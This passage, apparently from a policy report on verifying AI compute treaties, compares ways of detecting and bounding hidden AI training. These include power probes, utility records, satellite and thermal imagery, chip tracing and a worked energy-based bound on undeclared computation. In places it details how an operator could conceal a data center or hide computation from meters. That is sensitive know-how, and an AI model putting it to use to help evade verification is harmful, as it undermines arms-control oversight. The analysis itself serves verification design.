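A verifier could sample more slowly. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their recordings from about ten million samples a second to 38,000, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. Horvath and colleagues sampled about 500,000 times faster than this reduced rate, because their attack on weights depends on detail within single clock ticks. Slower sampling therefore looks like a good way to protect weights with little loss of accuracy.

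A slow probe protects a model's architecture less well, because the order and length of the layers show up in slower parts of the signal. The accuracy figures come from undisguised work on one chip, so they don't show how well a slow probe would do against an operator who is hiding something. The operator also needs assurance that the probe is slow. A simple electrical filter between the clamp and the recorder, which both sides can inspect, would be more convincing than a software setting.

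The raw signal would be better protected if the device itself classified the work and then erased its recording of the current. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors read the devices' logs on site, under the owner's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do. The owner could also open a random sample of devices to look for unauthorized functions.

But these inspections create a conflict, because the operator wants to know exactly what the device does and the verifier wants to keep the classifier secret. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, evaders who had seen how the classifier worked escaped it up to 94% of the time, until it was retrained. Letting the operator inspect the circuits and outputs while the classifier stays sealed might satisfy both sides, but each would then rely on hardware it could not fully examine.

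The device could release only a verdict, such as "consistent with the declaration" or "inspect", which would limit how much even a malicious device could leak. One yes-or-no answer a day for a whole site is 100 bits in 100 days, enough to leak about six model weights at 16 bits each. The answers would have to come on a fixed schedule, because their timing could otherwise leak more information. Separate daily answers for 29,000 chips would total about 360 kilobytes over the same period, still far smaller than a frontier model.

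A verdict without the underlying data is enough for screening, but a government accused based on it can say the device was wrong and ask for the data. If the device has erased the data, nobody can check. If it has kept an encrypted copy, the device still holds the operator's secrets, and both sides must agree in advance who may decrypt the copy.

Researchers could also begin with models that have few secrets to protect. Under a 2026 proposal for an open telemetry observatory, publicly funded clusters would publish their chips' counter readings together with a record of what the chips were running. The observatory would start with Alps, a Swiss cluster of more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, which developers used to build Apertus, a model with public weights and training data. The proposal was inspired by Galmon, a network of receivers that volunteers set up within about two months of a week-long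 failure of Europe's Galileo navigation satellites in 2019. Unlike Galileo's broadcasts, however, a cluster's readings are available to everyone only if its operator chooses to publish them.

The observatory could not catch operators who cheat, because participation would be voluntary and they could forge their counter readings. According to the proposal itself, the observatory would mostly reveal clusters that nobody is worried about, and a company might offer participation as a substitute for real verification. The data would still be useful, because labeled recordings from a large working cluster would show whether the patterns found on a few chips also appear at that scale.

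### The measuring points compared

A fast meter on a site's main feeds comes closest to being cheap, hard to fake and private while still providing useful information. A few instruments cover the site, their readings don't pass through the chips' software, and two samples a second is one ten-billionth of the rate Horvath and colleagues used to extract weights. The case for it is still unproven, because Kimpson and colleagues tested their method only in simulation. The device counts in the table are for the 29,000-chip example.

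| Measuring point | Cost | What the verifier must trust or secure | Information exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing meter at the grid connection | Lowest, since the meter is already there | The utility, and the absence of other power sources | Total energy; when large jobs start and stop |
| Fast meter on the main feeds | A handful of instruments, site access and inspections | The meters, and a complete map of cables and generators | As above, plus the length of a training step |
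| Meter on each server's supply | About 3,600 meters, with seals and random checks | Every meter and every server's feeds | Which servers are busy, and how hard they work |
| Off-chip probe on each chip | 29,000 probes with computers, and probably continuous monitoring | The probes, their computers and all of each chip's feeds | Kind of work; possibly architecture and user text |
| On-chip counters | Almost nothing to read; new secure hardware to make them trustworthy | The chipmaker, the firmware and the reading path | Kind of work and memory use; possibly architecture |

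## Finding undeclared sites with electricity data and intelligence methods

A verifier has no sensors at an undeclared site, but utility billing records cover every customer on the grid, including any that hide AI chips. The verifier could search those records for large loads with no other explanation.

*How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 taxonomy of verification methods, describes the pattern to look for as a high load that stays nearly flat day and night. Most commercial buildings draw much less at night. The taxonomy puts a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 MW, or 1 kW per chip. At 40% utilization, it would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so 10 MW is close to the smallest site that could exceed a 10^26 FLOP limit within a year.

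Many other customers draw 10 MW around the clock. The taxonomy cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many corporate and Chinese sites. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses also run day and night.

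Smaller clusters are even harder to pick out. A thousand H100-equivalents draw about 1 MW, which is normal for a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. A hundred draw about 100 kW, which would go unnoticed among the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States. Yet those hundred chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in the same 290 days.

The search also depends on access to utilities' records. A government can order its own utilities to hand them over, but a foreign verifier must either get the consent of the state it suspects or obtain them through espionage.

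Utility records miss electricity that data centers generate on site. On-site generation used to be unusual enough to look suspicious, but companies in a hurry to build are increasingly turning to it, according to Connecticut Public's *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (2026). As more honest operators generate their own power, a private power plant becomes weaker evidence of concealment, and grid records cover less of the industry. Generators need fuel, so a verifier could also ask for gas records, but that would need cooperation from another set of companies.

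For these reasons, *How to Catch a GPU* treats power monitoring mainly as a complement to satellite and aerial surveillance. A hidden data center that looks like an ordinary building may still draw an unusually large amount of power, and one with its own generators may still look unusual from above.

### A test in an open country

The United States should be one of the easier places to estimate data centers' electricity use, because commercial firms sell lists of the sites and anyone can buy satellite images of them. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Nature Sustainability, November 2026), Guidi, Dominici and colleagues estimated the electricity use of 403 "hyperscale" sites, the largest class of data center, between May 2024 and April 2025. The study's purpose was environmental, but it also shows how much outsiders can learn about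 electricity use without the operators' help.

The researchers began with 675 sites from a commercial data provider and checked them against satellite imagery and building maps. They kept the 403 for which they could establish a floor area. For nearly all of these they also had the site's power capacity, meaning the most its electrical equipment can deliver, and they used a statistical model to fill in the other six. They then multiplied capacity by the hours in a year and by a load factor, the share of capacity that a site uses on average:

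403 sites × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.58 ≈ 82 terawatt-hours.

Load factors from 0.48 to 0.70 gave a range of 68 to 99 terawatt-hours. The calculation used no meter readings, so a half-empty site would get the same estimate as an identical site running at full capacity. The method therefore can't reveal an unusual load.

The uncertainty is also large compared with the electricity use a verifier would be trying to detect. A hidden 10 MW site uses about 0.09 terawatt-hours a year, less than one three-hundredth of the gap between the low and high totals. For a single average site, the same load factors give estimates of power use from 19 to 28 MW. The difference could power about 7,300 H100s at 1.2 kW each.

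Gianluca Guidi, the lead author, told Connecticut Public that the study gives "a floor estimate". In the paper, however, he and his colleagues decline to call the total a formal lower bound, because missing sites make it too low but the load factor could make it too low or too high. Can Hankendi, a Boston University researcher who was not involved, considered the assumptions reasonable and the results good enough as ballpark numbers. Estimates this rough are useful for energy policy but much too coarse for finding one hidden site.

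Guidi and colleagues also couldn't separate AI from other computing, or training from inference, because operators don't publish what each site runs. Even exact energy figures for every building on their list would not have shown which ones a treaty on AI training should cover.

The study's estimate for Virginia can be roughly compared with a utility's. The study's 142 sites there used the equivalent of about 15% of the electricity sold in the state, according to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*. Dominion Energy, the state's largest seller of electricity, estimates that data centers bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The percentages aren't directly comparable, since Dominion's covers one company's sales and includes smaller data centers. But Dominion can use customers' bills, which the researchers didn't have, so they relied on capacities and floor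 areas.

No federal agency collects such figures for the whole country. Grist explains that surveys of utilities usually sort customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation. An infrastructure bill before the Senate would direct the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, to measure data centers' electricity use explicitly. This would give a verifier a much better baseline, but a data center registered as another kind of business, such as a paper mill, would still be misclassified unless someone checked.

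An inventory also goes out of date quickly. Guidi told CBS News in *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity as some* that the analysis took two years, and that more than twice as many large sites now operate in the country, with another 2,000 planned or under development. Legitimate construction on that scale adds many new loads that a hidden site could blend in with.

The study is a fair test of what outsiders can infer without meter data. It doesn't test the stronger method, in which a government orders every utility to list its large, steady customers and then sends someone to check any it can't identify. That search would start from actual consumption and could find sites missing from every commercial list.

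### What satellites can see

Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's consent, even if it never appears in a utility's records. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an imagery analyst examined two known sites, one to follow construction over time and the other to identify equipment.

The first was a planned 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The analyst compared pictures from May 2024 to November 2025 with announcements by its builder, Khazna. Khazna said in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free picture from the day before showed disturbed soil and the outline of the site. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but a picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant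 something else by "steel structures", but its timetable also slipped, from operation by the third quarter of 2025 to completion of a first phase in December 2026.

The second site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which was already running. The analyst identified the main hall, three substations, gas turbines, backup generators and two kinds of cooling equipment. One substation was about the same size as another that the local utility had rated at 150 MW, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity, and the utility's later plans broadly confirmed it. Estimates from the cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

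Imagery can also reveal on-site generators that grid records miss, as it did at Colossus. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. The photographs came from a chartered plane, though the analyst thinks satellite images could have worked as well. By October, after public complaints, a satellite image showed 12 turbines.

Both case studies began with a known address. The Federation of American Scientists report concludes that ordinary satellite imagery is poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because even very large ones can look like generic industrial buildings. Imagery works best on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and it can't show the chips inside. This fits how the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images. According to Wasil and colleagues, the agency uses them to evaluate states' declarations and plan inspections.

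*How to Catch a GPU* gives a more optimistic assessment of large sites, rating satellite detection as reliable above 10 MW if nobody is hiding anything. Its main evidence is a classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The paper acknowledges that its 10 MW boundary rests on this one analysis. It also gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier, and without one nobody can estimate how many warehouses and factories a nationwide search would wrongly flag.

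The boundary is near 10 MW because of cooling. A 10 MW cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers, which are uneconomic below 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of tall towers beside a small building is unusual. But 3% of a million small buildings is still 30,000, and the taxonomy doesn't estimate how many of those have towers as large as a data center's. At 1 MW, a data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals and supermarkets. At 100 kW, it fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

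Resolution and price also limit a search. Free imagery from Europe's Copernicus program has pixels 10 meters wide, so a building of 2,000 square meters would cover about 20 of them, far too few to identify a cooling tower. The analyst recommends pixels of 50 centimeters or less for identifying equipment. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer, or $1.5 million for a single pass over 100,000 square kilometers. A government could easily afford that, and intelligence agencies have their own satellites. Trained people or reliable software to examine the images are probably scarcer than the images themselves.

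Thermal imagery may do better, because a data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for concealed sites. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, at which a 2,000-square-meter building would cover about 160 pixels. According to the Federation of American Scientists report, heat from data halls, chillers and substations should be visible at that resolution, but the report leaves testing this to future research.

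Heat could also show whether a finished building is in use, which is hard to tell from ordinary pictures. It would not show what the building is used for, since smelters and cryptocurrency mines also give off a lot of heat. An operator could weaken the signal by building underground or piping the heat into a large body of water.

### People, purchases and signals

Tracing chips avoids the need to distinguish AI data centers from other large electricity users, because smelters and hospitals have no reason to buy thousands of AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* uses figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. According to the taxonomy, further work could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a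 million chips unaccounted for.

That number gives a rough but very high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips could fill a hundred clusters of 10,000. The limit also assumes that chips with known owners are in declared buildings. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers gives the location of only 15% of the world's chips, so a company could own chips openly and still keep some in an undeclared building.

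The search becomes easier if the agreement also tracks every new chip from the factory onward. Hidden sites could then contain only chips made before tracking began, so the verifier would have to find that stock only once. The operator could not replace those chips as they failed without also evading the tracking system.

Customs records can reveal chips on their way to a site. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a surge in a region's chip imports beyond what its declared data centers need. They cite Blue Lantern, a US program in which officials check the end users of exported military equipment before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. These methods are weaker against a country that makes its own chips, because domestic deliveries don't pass through customs.

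Banks can look for payments for chips. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, 10,000 chips cost $300 million, which a bank could notice. A hundred chips cost $3 million, which is a routine purchase for a mid-size company. Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent the system under which US banks report suspicious transactions to the government. In the early 2010s, one such report led investigators to an international bribery scheme, from which they seized more than $100 million. The system depends on banks that answer to the verifier, so a state could avoid it by paying for chips through its own banks.

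Someone who works at a site can reveal both its location and its purpose, which no outside measurement can do. Wasil and colleagues propose rewards, legal protection and secure channels for whistleblowers. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. After three informants revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, the bank paid $415 million to settle and the informants received $83 million.

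The comparison is encouraging for cases where a company breaks its own country's law. It is much less encouraging for a secret government project, where an informant might be prosecuted for treason and would need a foreign power's protection to collect any reward. Wasil and colleagues recognize that a determined violator may cut its staff off from the verifier, and they suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy. But interviews require the state's consent and reach only people the verifier can name, so they are better at catching secret work by known researchers than at finding a building whose staff the verifier hasn't identified.

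Signals intelligence is less promising than the enormous amount of data inside a training cluster would suggest, because the chips exchange that data on an internal network that outsiders can't observe. External traffic, such as downloads of data and software, is modest and irregular, and an operator can disconnect the cluster from the internet altogether. *How to Catch a GPU* considers only network traffic when it assesses signals intelligence. Intercepted messages between the people who order, build and run a site might reveal far more, but public research offers little basis for estimating how often they would.

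Sensors for vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions can help once there is a suspected location. Seismic sensors, for example, might detect the compressors and fans of an underground site hidden from cameras. But the sensors have to be close to the site, so the taxonomy classes them as a tool for confirmation rather than search.

| Method | What it can detect | Useful size | Whose consent | Main ways it fails |
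|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility records | A large, steady load | About 10 MW and above, with other evidence | The utility's and its government's, unless a spy gets the data | On-site generation; similar industrial loads |
| Satellite photographs | Construction, substations, generators, cooling | From about 10 MW; best above 50 to 100 MW | Nobody's | Cloud; generic or underground buildings |
| Aircraft and drones | The same features in more detail | Similar to satellites | The state's, to use its airspace | The state refuses overflight |
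| Thermal imagery | Heat from equipment in use | Not yet established | Nobody's, from orbit | Underground sites; heat piped into water; other hot industry |
| Whistleblowers | Location and purpose | Depends on how many people know | The informant's | Small, isolated or frightened staff |
| Interviews | Secret work by known staff | Depends on how many people know | The state's and the employer's | Coached answers; staff missing from the list |
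| Customs records | Shipments of chips and equipment | Large surges in imports | The governments that hold the records | Domestic or older chips |
| Financial records | Large purchases | Hundreds of millions of dollars stand out most | Banks and their governments | Shell companies; state banks |
| Signals intelligence | Network traffic to and from a site | Weak at any size | Nobody's | Isolated networks |
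| Seismic and acoustic sensors | Vibration and noise from cooling | Confirmation only | Usually the state's, to place sensors nearby | Damping |

According to *How to Catch a GPU*, none of these methods rules out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the operator actively conceals it, though a site near the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. The taxonomy concludes that the search for hidden sites is the first part of an agreement to fail as the compute threshold falls. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones hold up better because both start with chips that are already on record.

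### How many flags would be right

Suppose a country has 2,000 sites that use enough electricity to be worth checking, and 4 of them secretly house AI chips. Suppose also that a test flags 90% of the hidden AI sites and 5% of the other sites.

- Hidden sites flagged: 4 × 0.90 = 3.6
- Innocent sites flagged: 1,996 × 0.05 ≈ 100
- Share of flags that are right: 3.6 ÷ 103.4 ≈ 3.5%

The test reduces 2,000 candidates to about 103, which probably include most of the hidden sites. But the draft treaty caps challenge inspections at 20 a year, so visiting all 103 would take more than five years.

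Electricity data alone may produce a false-flag rate above 5%. The 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States would make up almost 7% of a list of 2,000, and the 403 sites in the hyperscale study would make up about 20%. A test that looked only for large, flat loads would flag most of these sites. The verifier could exclude the sites it had already identified, but an operator could then hide AI chips at one of them.

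With a second test of equal quality, inspectors could visit only the sites that both tests flag. If the tests err independently, the second would flag 90% of the 3.6 hidden sites that the first found, or 3.24, and 5% of the 100 innocent sites that the first flagged, or about 5. About 39% of the sites flagged twice would then be hidden sites, and one year's inspections would cover all eight or so.

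Requiring both tests to flag a site means missing more violations. The chance that a given hidden site makes the final list falls from 90% to 81%, and the chance of catching all four falls from 66% to 43%. A verifier more worried about misses could inspect every site that either test flags. This would catch 99% of hidden sites but produce about 199 flags, only 2% of them correct.

Much of the improvement to 39% disappears if the second test is likely to wrongly flag the same sites as the first. The table below varies only this overlap in false flags. Each test still has an independent 90% chance of flagging a hidden site.

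| Chance that the second test also flags an innocent site that the first flagged | Innocent sites flagged twice | Share of double flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 5 | 39% |
| 20% | 20 | 14% |
| 50% | 50 | 6% |
| 100% | 100 | 3% |

Power and visual surveillance, which *How to Catch a GPU* describes as independent channels, are probably not independent in the sites they wrongly flag. An ordinary cloud data center would look suspicious in utility records because of its flat load, and in satellite images because of its large cooling plant. Thermal imagery probably overlaps with power records even more, because a site's heat tracks its electricity use. Chip purchases and whistleblowers are more useful for ruling out false flags from electricity data, since a smelter that looks suspicious to the utility has no AI chips for a customs officer or an employee to report.

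Researchers could measure the overlap by running two tests in a country whose sites they already know and counting the innocent sites that both flag. Until they do, 39% is best read as the most a second test of this quality is likely to achieve.

The two searches can also miss the same sites. A power search alone would miss a data center with its own generators, and a satellite search alone might miss one inside an old factory. But an operator who knows about both searches can put the generators and the chips in the same old factory. If operators do this, inspecting every site that either search flags would catch fewer than 99% of hidden sites, and only 90% if the misses overlapped completely.

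The four hidden sites may not be independent of one another either. If one government built them all and concealed them in the same way, a test is likely to find all four or none. The average number found is still 3.6, but the chance of finding nothing rises from one in 10,000 to as much as one in ten.

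## How much computation a power reading can bound

Even with a trusted meter, a verifier has to convert energy into a number of operations. The earlier worked examples did this by assuming a fixed power per chip and a fixed utilization. A cheating operator can break either assumption, and the energy a single chip uses per operation can vary more than twentyfold. Any reading is therefore consistent with a range of operation counts, and the width of that range determines which limits a verifier could enforce.

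### Why energy does not fix the number of operations

A chip spends energy when its transistors switch between 0 and 1. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* starts from a simple model of the chip's power:

P = rF + P0

- P is the power the chip draws, in watts.
- F is the number of operations it performs each second.
- r is the energy that each additional operation takes, measured in picojoules (trillionths of a joule).
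- P0 is the overhead, meaning the power that doesn't depend on how much the chip calculates, such as leakage current, cooling and idle circuits.

The meter measures only P. If 200 W remain after the verifier subtracts the overhead, the chip could be performing about 91 trillion operations a second at 2.19 picojoules each, or 182 trillion at 1.10 picojoules each. Those are the highest and lowest energies per operation that the researchers measured for 16-bit arithmetic on an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100.

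Number format has the largest effect on r. A chip can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and multiplying shorter numbers takes less circuitry. The researchers multiplied matrices of the same size in five formats and found that energy per operation differed by up to a factor of 13.5.

The data matter too, because a circuit uses less energy when fewer bits change from one number to the next. In the A100 tests, changing only the values in the matrices changed the energy per operation by a factor of 1.88. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a measurement in which an A100 drew 67% more power multiplying matrices of random numbers than matrices of the same size filled with fixed ones. It also cites a 2024 study that found changes of almost 40% and repeated some of its tests on newer and older chips. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU,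 and GPU Power* (2022) reports that the arrangement of the numbers also affects power, which rose as neighboring rows and columns became less alike.

Fetching a number from a chip's main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory beside the arithmetic circuits. Yet in these tests the A100's energy per operation changed by only 4% when the data came from farther away, because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it. A program that does less arithmetic on each number would show a larger difference.

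The value of r also rises with the square of the voltage. Chips lower their voltage when they run at a lower clock speed, and users can set the clock speed or cap the power, though they can't set the voltage directly (*Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS*, 2026). *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) found that H100 and H200 chips generally did more arithmetic per joule under stricter power caps. The A100 researchers didn't have permission to control the clock speed on their machine, so they estimated from typical voltages that changing it could change r by a factor of about 1.5.

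Even without varying the voltage, the researchers measured energy use ranging from 0.786 picojoules for an 8-bit multiplication of zeros to 19.5 picojoules for a 32-bit multiplication of the most demanding data, a factor of about 25.

Power readings and compute thresholds are also based on slightly different quantities. Developers usually calculate the size of a training run from the arithmetic the model requires, while a meter measures the energy used by everything the chip does. For example, a program that recalculates intermediate results to save memory uses energy on operations that the usual formula leaves out. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether FLOP counts are a good guide to energy use, even when developers are honest. The A100 study counts every operation the chip executes, including integer operations, which are not strictly FLOP.

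### The verifier's error bar

The study expresses the verifier's uncertainty as a number called beta (β). This is the largest amount of undeclared computation that a power reading can't rule out, divided by the computation the machine could do in the same period at its peak rate in the declared number format. A β of 0.1 means the operator could have hidden computation equal to as much as a tenth of that peak amount. β can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work.

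The calculation assumes that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really ran. The energy the site used then has three parts:

total energy = declared operations × their cost + hidden operations × their cost + overhead

A fair verifier can't raise an alarm if the declared work could account for all the measured energy, so it has to allow for the highest plausible energy per declared operation and the highest overhead. An operator can hide the most work if both were actually at their lowest. The difference between the energy the verifier allows for and the energy the declared work and overhead actually used is available for hidden work. Dividing it by the lowest energy per hidden operation gives the largest possible number of hidden operations.

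Dividing again by the machine's capacity gives the energy limit:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + ΔP0 ÷ (r_hidden × F_max)

Here h is utilization, the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The first term grows with h because uncertainty about how much energy declared work uses matters more when there is more of it. In the second term, ΔP0 is the range of possible overhead and F_max is the chip's peak rate in the declared format.

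Hidden work also has to fit on the machine. If the declared work uses a share h of the capacity, at most 1 − h is left over. The spare-capacity limit is

spare-capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

where γ is the ratio of the chip's peak rate in the hidden format to its peak rate in the declared format. The A100 can perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 312 trillion 16-bit ones, so γ is 2 when the declared work is 16-bit and the hidden work is 8-bit. β is the smaller of the two limits.

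The researchers measured the other inputs on A100 chips. They assumed that the verifier had confirmed the declared work ran in 16-bit arithmetic, which narrows its energy use to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. To find the least energy a hidden operation could use, they added increasing numbers of 8-bit operations to otherwise identical ten-second periods and measured the rise in total energy. The result was 0.51 picojoules per operation, less than the 0.786 above because the chip was already on and its overhead already counted. To measure the overhead, they took 25 readings of the chip in different idle states, from 62.9 W when cold to 96.2 W just after a heavy job. Allowing for a 5% meter error in each direction widened the range to 41.2 W.

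At h = 1, the energy limit is then

(2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 312) ≈ 2.14 + 0.26 = 2.4

The units work out because picojoules multiplied by trillions of operations per second give watts. An operator can't reach 2.4, since at h = 1 the declared work occupies the whole machine. The worst case comes where the rising energy limit meets the falling spare-capacity limit:

2.14h + 0.26 = 2 × (1 − h), which gives h ≈ 0.42

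β = 2 × 2.4 ÷ 4.14 ≈ 1.16

So when an operator declares work that uses 42% of a chip's capacity, the energy reading can't rule out hidden work exceeding the most the chip could have done in 16-bit arithmetic over the whole period. The table applies the same formulas to other levels of declared utilization.

| Declared utilization | Energy limit | Spare-capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
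| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

A verifier could calculate the spare-capacity limit without the meter, using the number of chips, their published speed and the declaration. In this model, the energy reading adds nothing to the chip count once declared utilization passes 42%. At 40%, the figure used earlier for large training runs, the reading lowers the limit only from 1.20 to 1.11. It is much more useful at lightly used sites, lowering the limit from 2.00 to 0.26 if the operator says the chips are on but idle.

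These figures are deliberately generous to the cheater. The spare-capacity limit counts every unused operation as available, but a chip that reaches 40% utilization in training spends much of the remaining time waiting for data or for other chips. The worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.91 when the published peak speeds are replaced with the speeds that the researchers' own programs reached. The hidden operations that used the least energy were multiplications of zeros, which produce nothing useful. β is calculated as if the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work could all be at their most favorable for the cheater at once, which may be impossible in practice.

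The researchers tested how much of this room a real operator could use by building runs that passed the energy test while hiding work equal to at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 at the clock speeds they tested. Even 0.41 is too high for an energy reading alone to verify a limit at a large site. On the 29,000 H100s in the earlier example, it amounts to about 10^26 operations over 100 days, as much as the declared run.

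### What it takes to reduce the bound

The study then adds checks and assumptions one at a time and recalculates β after each. The final β is 0.059, about a twentieth of the starting value. The last column of the table shows how many extra operations each step would still allow alongside the declared 10^26 FLOP run in the 29,000-chip example, if H100s behaved like the A100s in the tests. These figures use that run's 40% utilization instead of the worst case.

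| What the verifier knows or assumes | What this requires of the operator | Worst-case β | Room for hidden operations in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in 16-bit arithmetic | Evidence of the number format | 1.16 | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-execution at a known clock speed | The program and its data; a locked or observable clock | 0.34 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
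| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in a real language model | Nothing, since this is an assumption about what the operator would hide | 0.071 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| The chips were loaded with work throughout | Continuous work, with no chip left cold | 0.059 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

Re-execution lets the verifier measure the energy that the declared work should have used, instead of allowing for anything between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The verifier reruns the work on its own chips with the data that the operator actually used. To make this possible, the operator has to hand over the program, its inputs and enough of the model to repeat the calculation, which reveals much more than a power reading does.

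The verifier's chips won't use exactly the same energy as the operator's. The researchers repeated their measurements on three more A100s of the same model and found that the energy use agreed to within 2% to 3%. They then assumed a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, which gives the β of 0.34 in the table. They didn't measure the difference between chip generations or between cooling systems. If the two sides used chips from different manufacturers and the difference were 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54.

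The verifier must also know the operator's clock speed, because it determines the voltage. Without it, the energy used by the declared work could differ from the rerun's estimate by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction, and β stays at about 1. Re-execution would then barely tighten the energy bound, although it would still show that the declared work was genuine. The study suggests three ways to learn the clock speed, none of which is ready to use: the chip could report it in a form that the operator can't forge, the site could lock the clock under an agreed policy, or an antenna beside the rack could pick it up from the chip's emissions.

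An operator could explain extra energy use by saying that legitimate work ran at a less efficient setting, which is a serious problem for compute accounting. The verifier would also have to allow for sampling error, because the scheme reruns only part of the work.

The next step, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from an assumption, not a check. The researchers measured a layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, running mostly in 8-bit arithmetic on real text. Each operation took at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. If all useful hidden work takes at least this much energy per operation, the same spare energy allows only about a fifth as many operations. But the researchers tested just two arrangements of the layer and don't claim that every useful computation takes this much. An operator who found a way to do useful work with less energy per operation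 could do more hidden computation than 0.071 suggests, and the meter wouldn't show it.

The last step narrows the range of overhead. A chip that has been working all along can't have the overhead of a cold one, so the verifier can ignore the lowest idle readings. This reduces the range from 41.2 W to 31.3 W and lowers β to 0.059. Overhead would then account for about 70% of the remaining uncertainty. A trusted sensor that measured overhead directly could reduce β to 0.030, but would require more equipment inside the operator's building.

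A verifier who did everything in the table except assume a minimum energy for hidden work could lower β only to 0.28. For a limit on training in particular, the researchers instead assume that a secret frontier training run would use 16-bit arithmetic. They think this is very likely, since 8-bit integer arithmetic isn't a practical way to train such a model from scratch. Hidden 16-bit operations use at least 0.76 picojoules each and run no faster than the declared work. That lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66 with the power reading and format check alone, and from 0.34 to 0.23 with re-execution. The assumption seems reasonable for an A100 but is weaker for the H100 and later chips, which also offer 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that some developers already use in training.

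How low β has to be depends on the agreement. Hidden work of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is about an eighth of a 10^26 threshold, so the full set of checks could support that threshold at a site with 29,000 H100s. At a site with 200,000 H100s, 5.9% of capacity over 100 days is about 10^26 FLOP. The checks could not support the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP even at the smaller site.

### What the A100 measurements leave out

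The study's formulas are general, but its numbers come from one model of chip, tested one chip at a time. The researchers read the energy from the chip's own counter, although their method calls for a meter that the operator can't control. That was reasonable in a laboratory where nobody was cheating. They used measurement periods of about 1.5 seconds or longer so that short gaps in the readings would matter less. The A100's power readings cover only a quarter of the time, and Nvidia doesn't document whether the energy counter has the same gaps. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) reports tests of the built-in sensors on more than 70 Nvidia chips, including comparisons with an external meter. A similar comparison on the A100s would show how much the 5% allowance for meter error matters.

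The missing voltage measurements are a bigger gap. In the main tests, the clock stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz, so the 1.16 doesn't cover an operator who slows the chip down. Operators can do this on newer chips. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that lowers the clock on H100 and GB200 chips to save energy, while the hardware adjusts the voltage. It also notes that slowing one stage of a job can keep other chips waiting and drawing power for longer, so a lower clock doesn't always save energy overall. Until someone repeats the measurements across the full range of clock speeds, the verifier should treat 1.16 as possibly too low, despite the generous assumptions behind it.

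### An estimator with a much smaller average error

Research on how accurately power readings can estimate the size of an ordinary training run looks far more encouraging at first, but it doesn't address how much an operator could hide.

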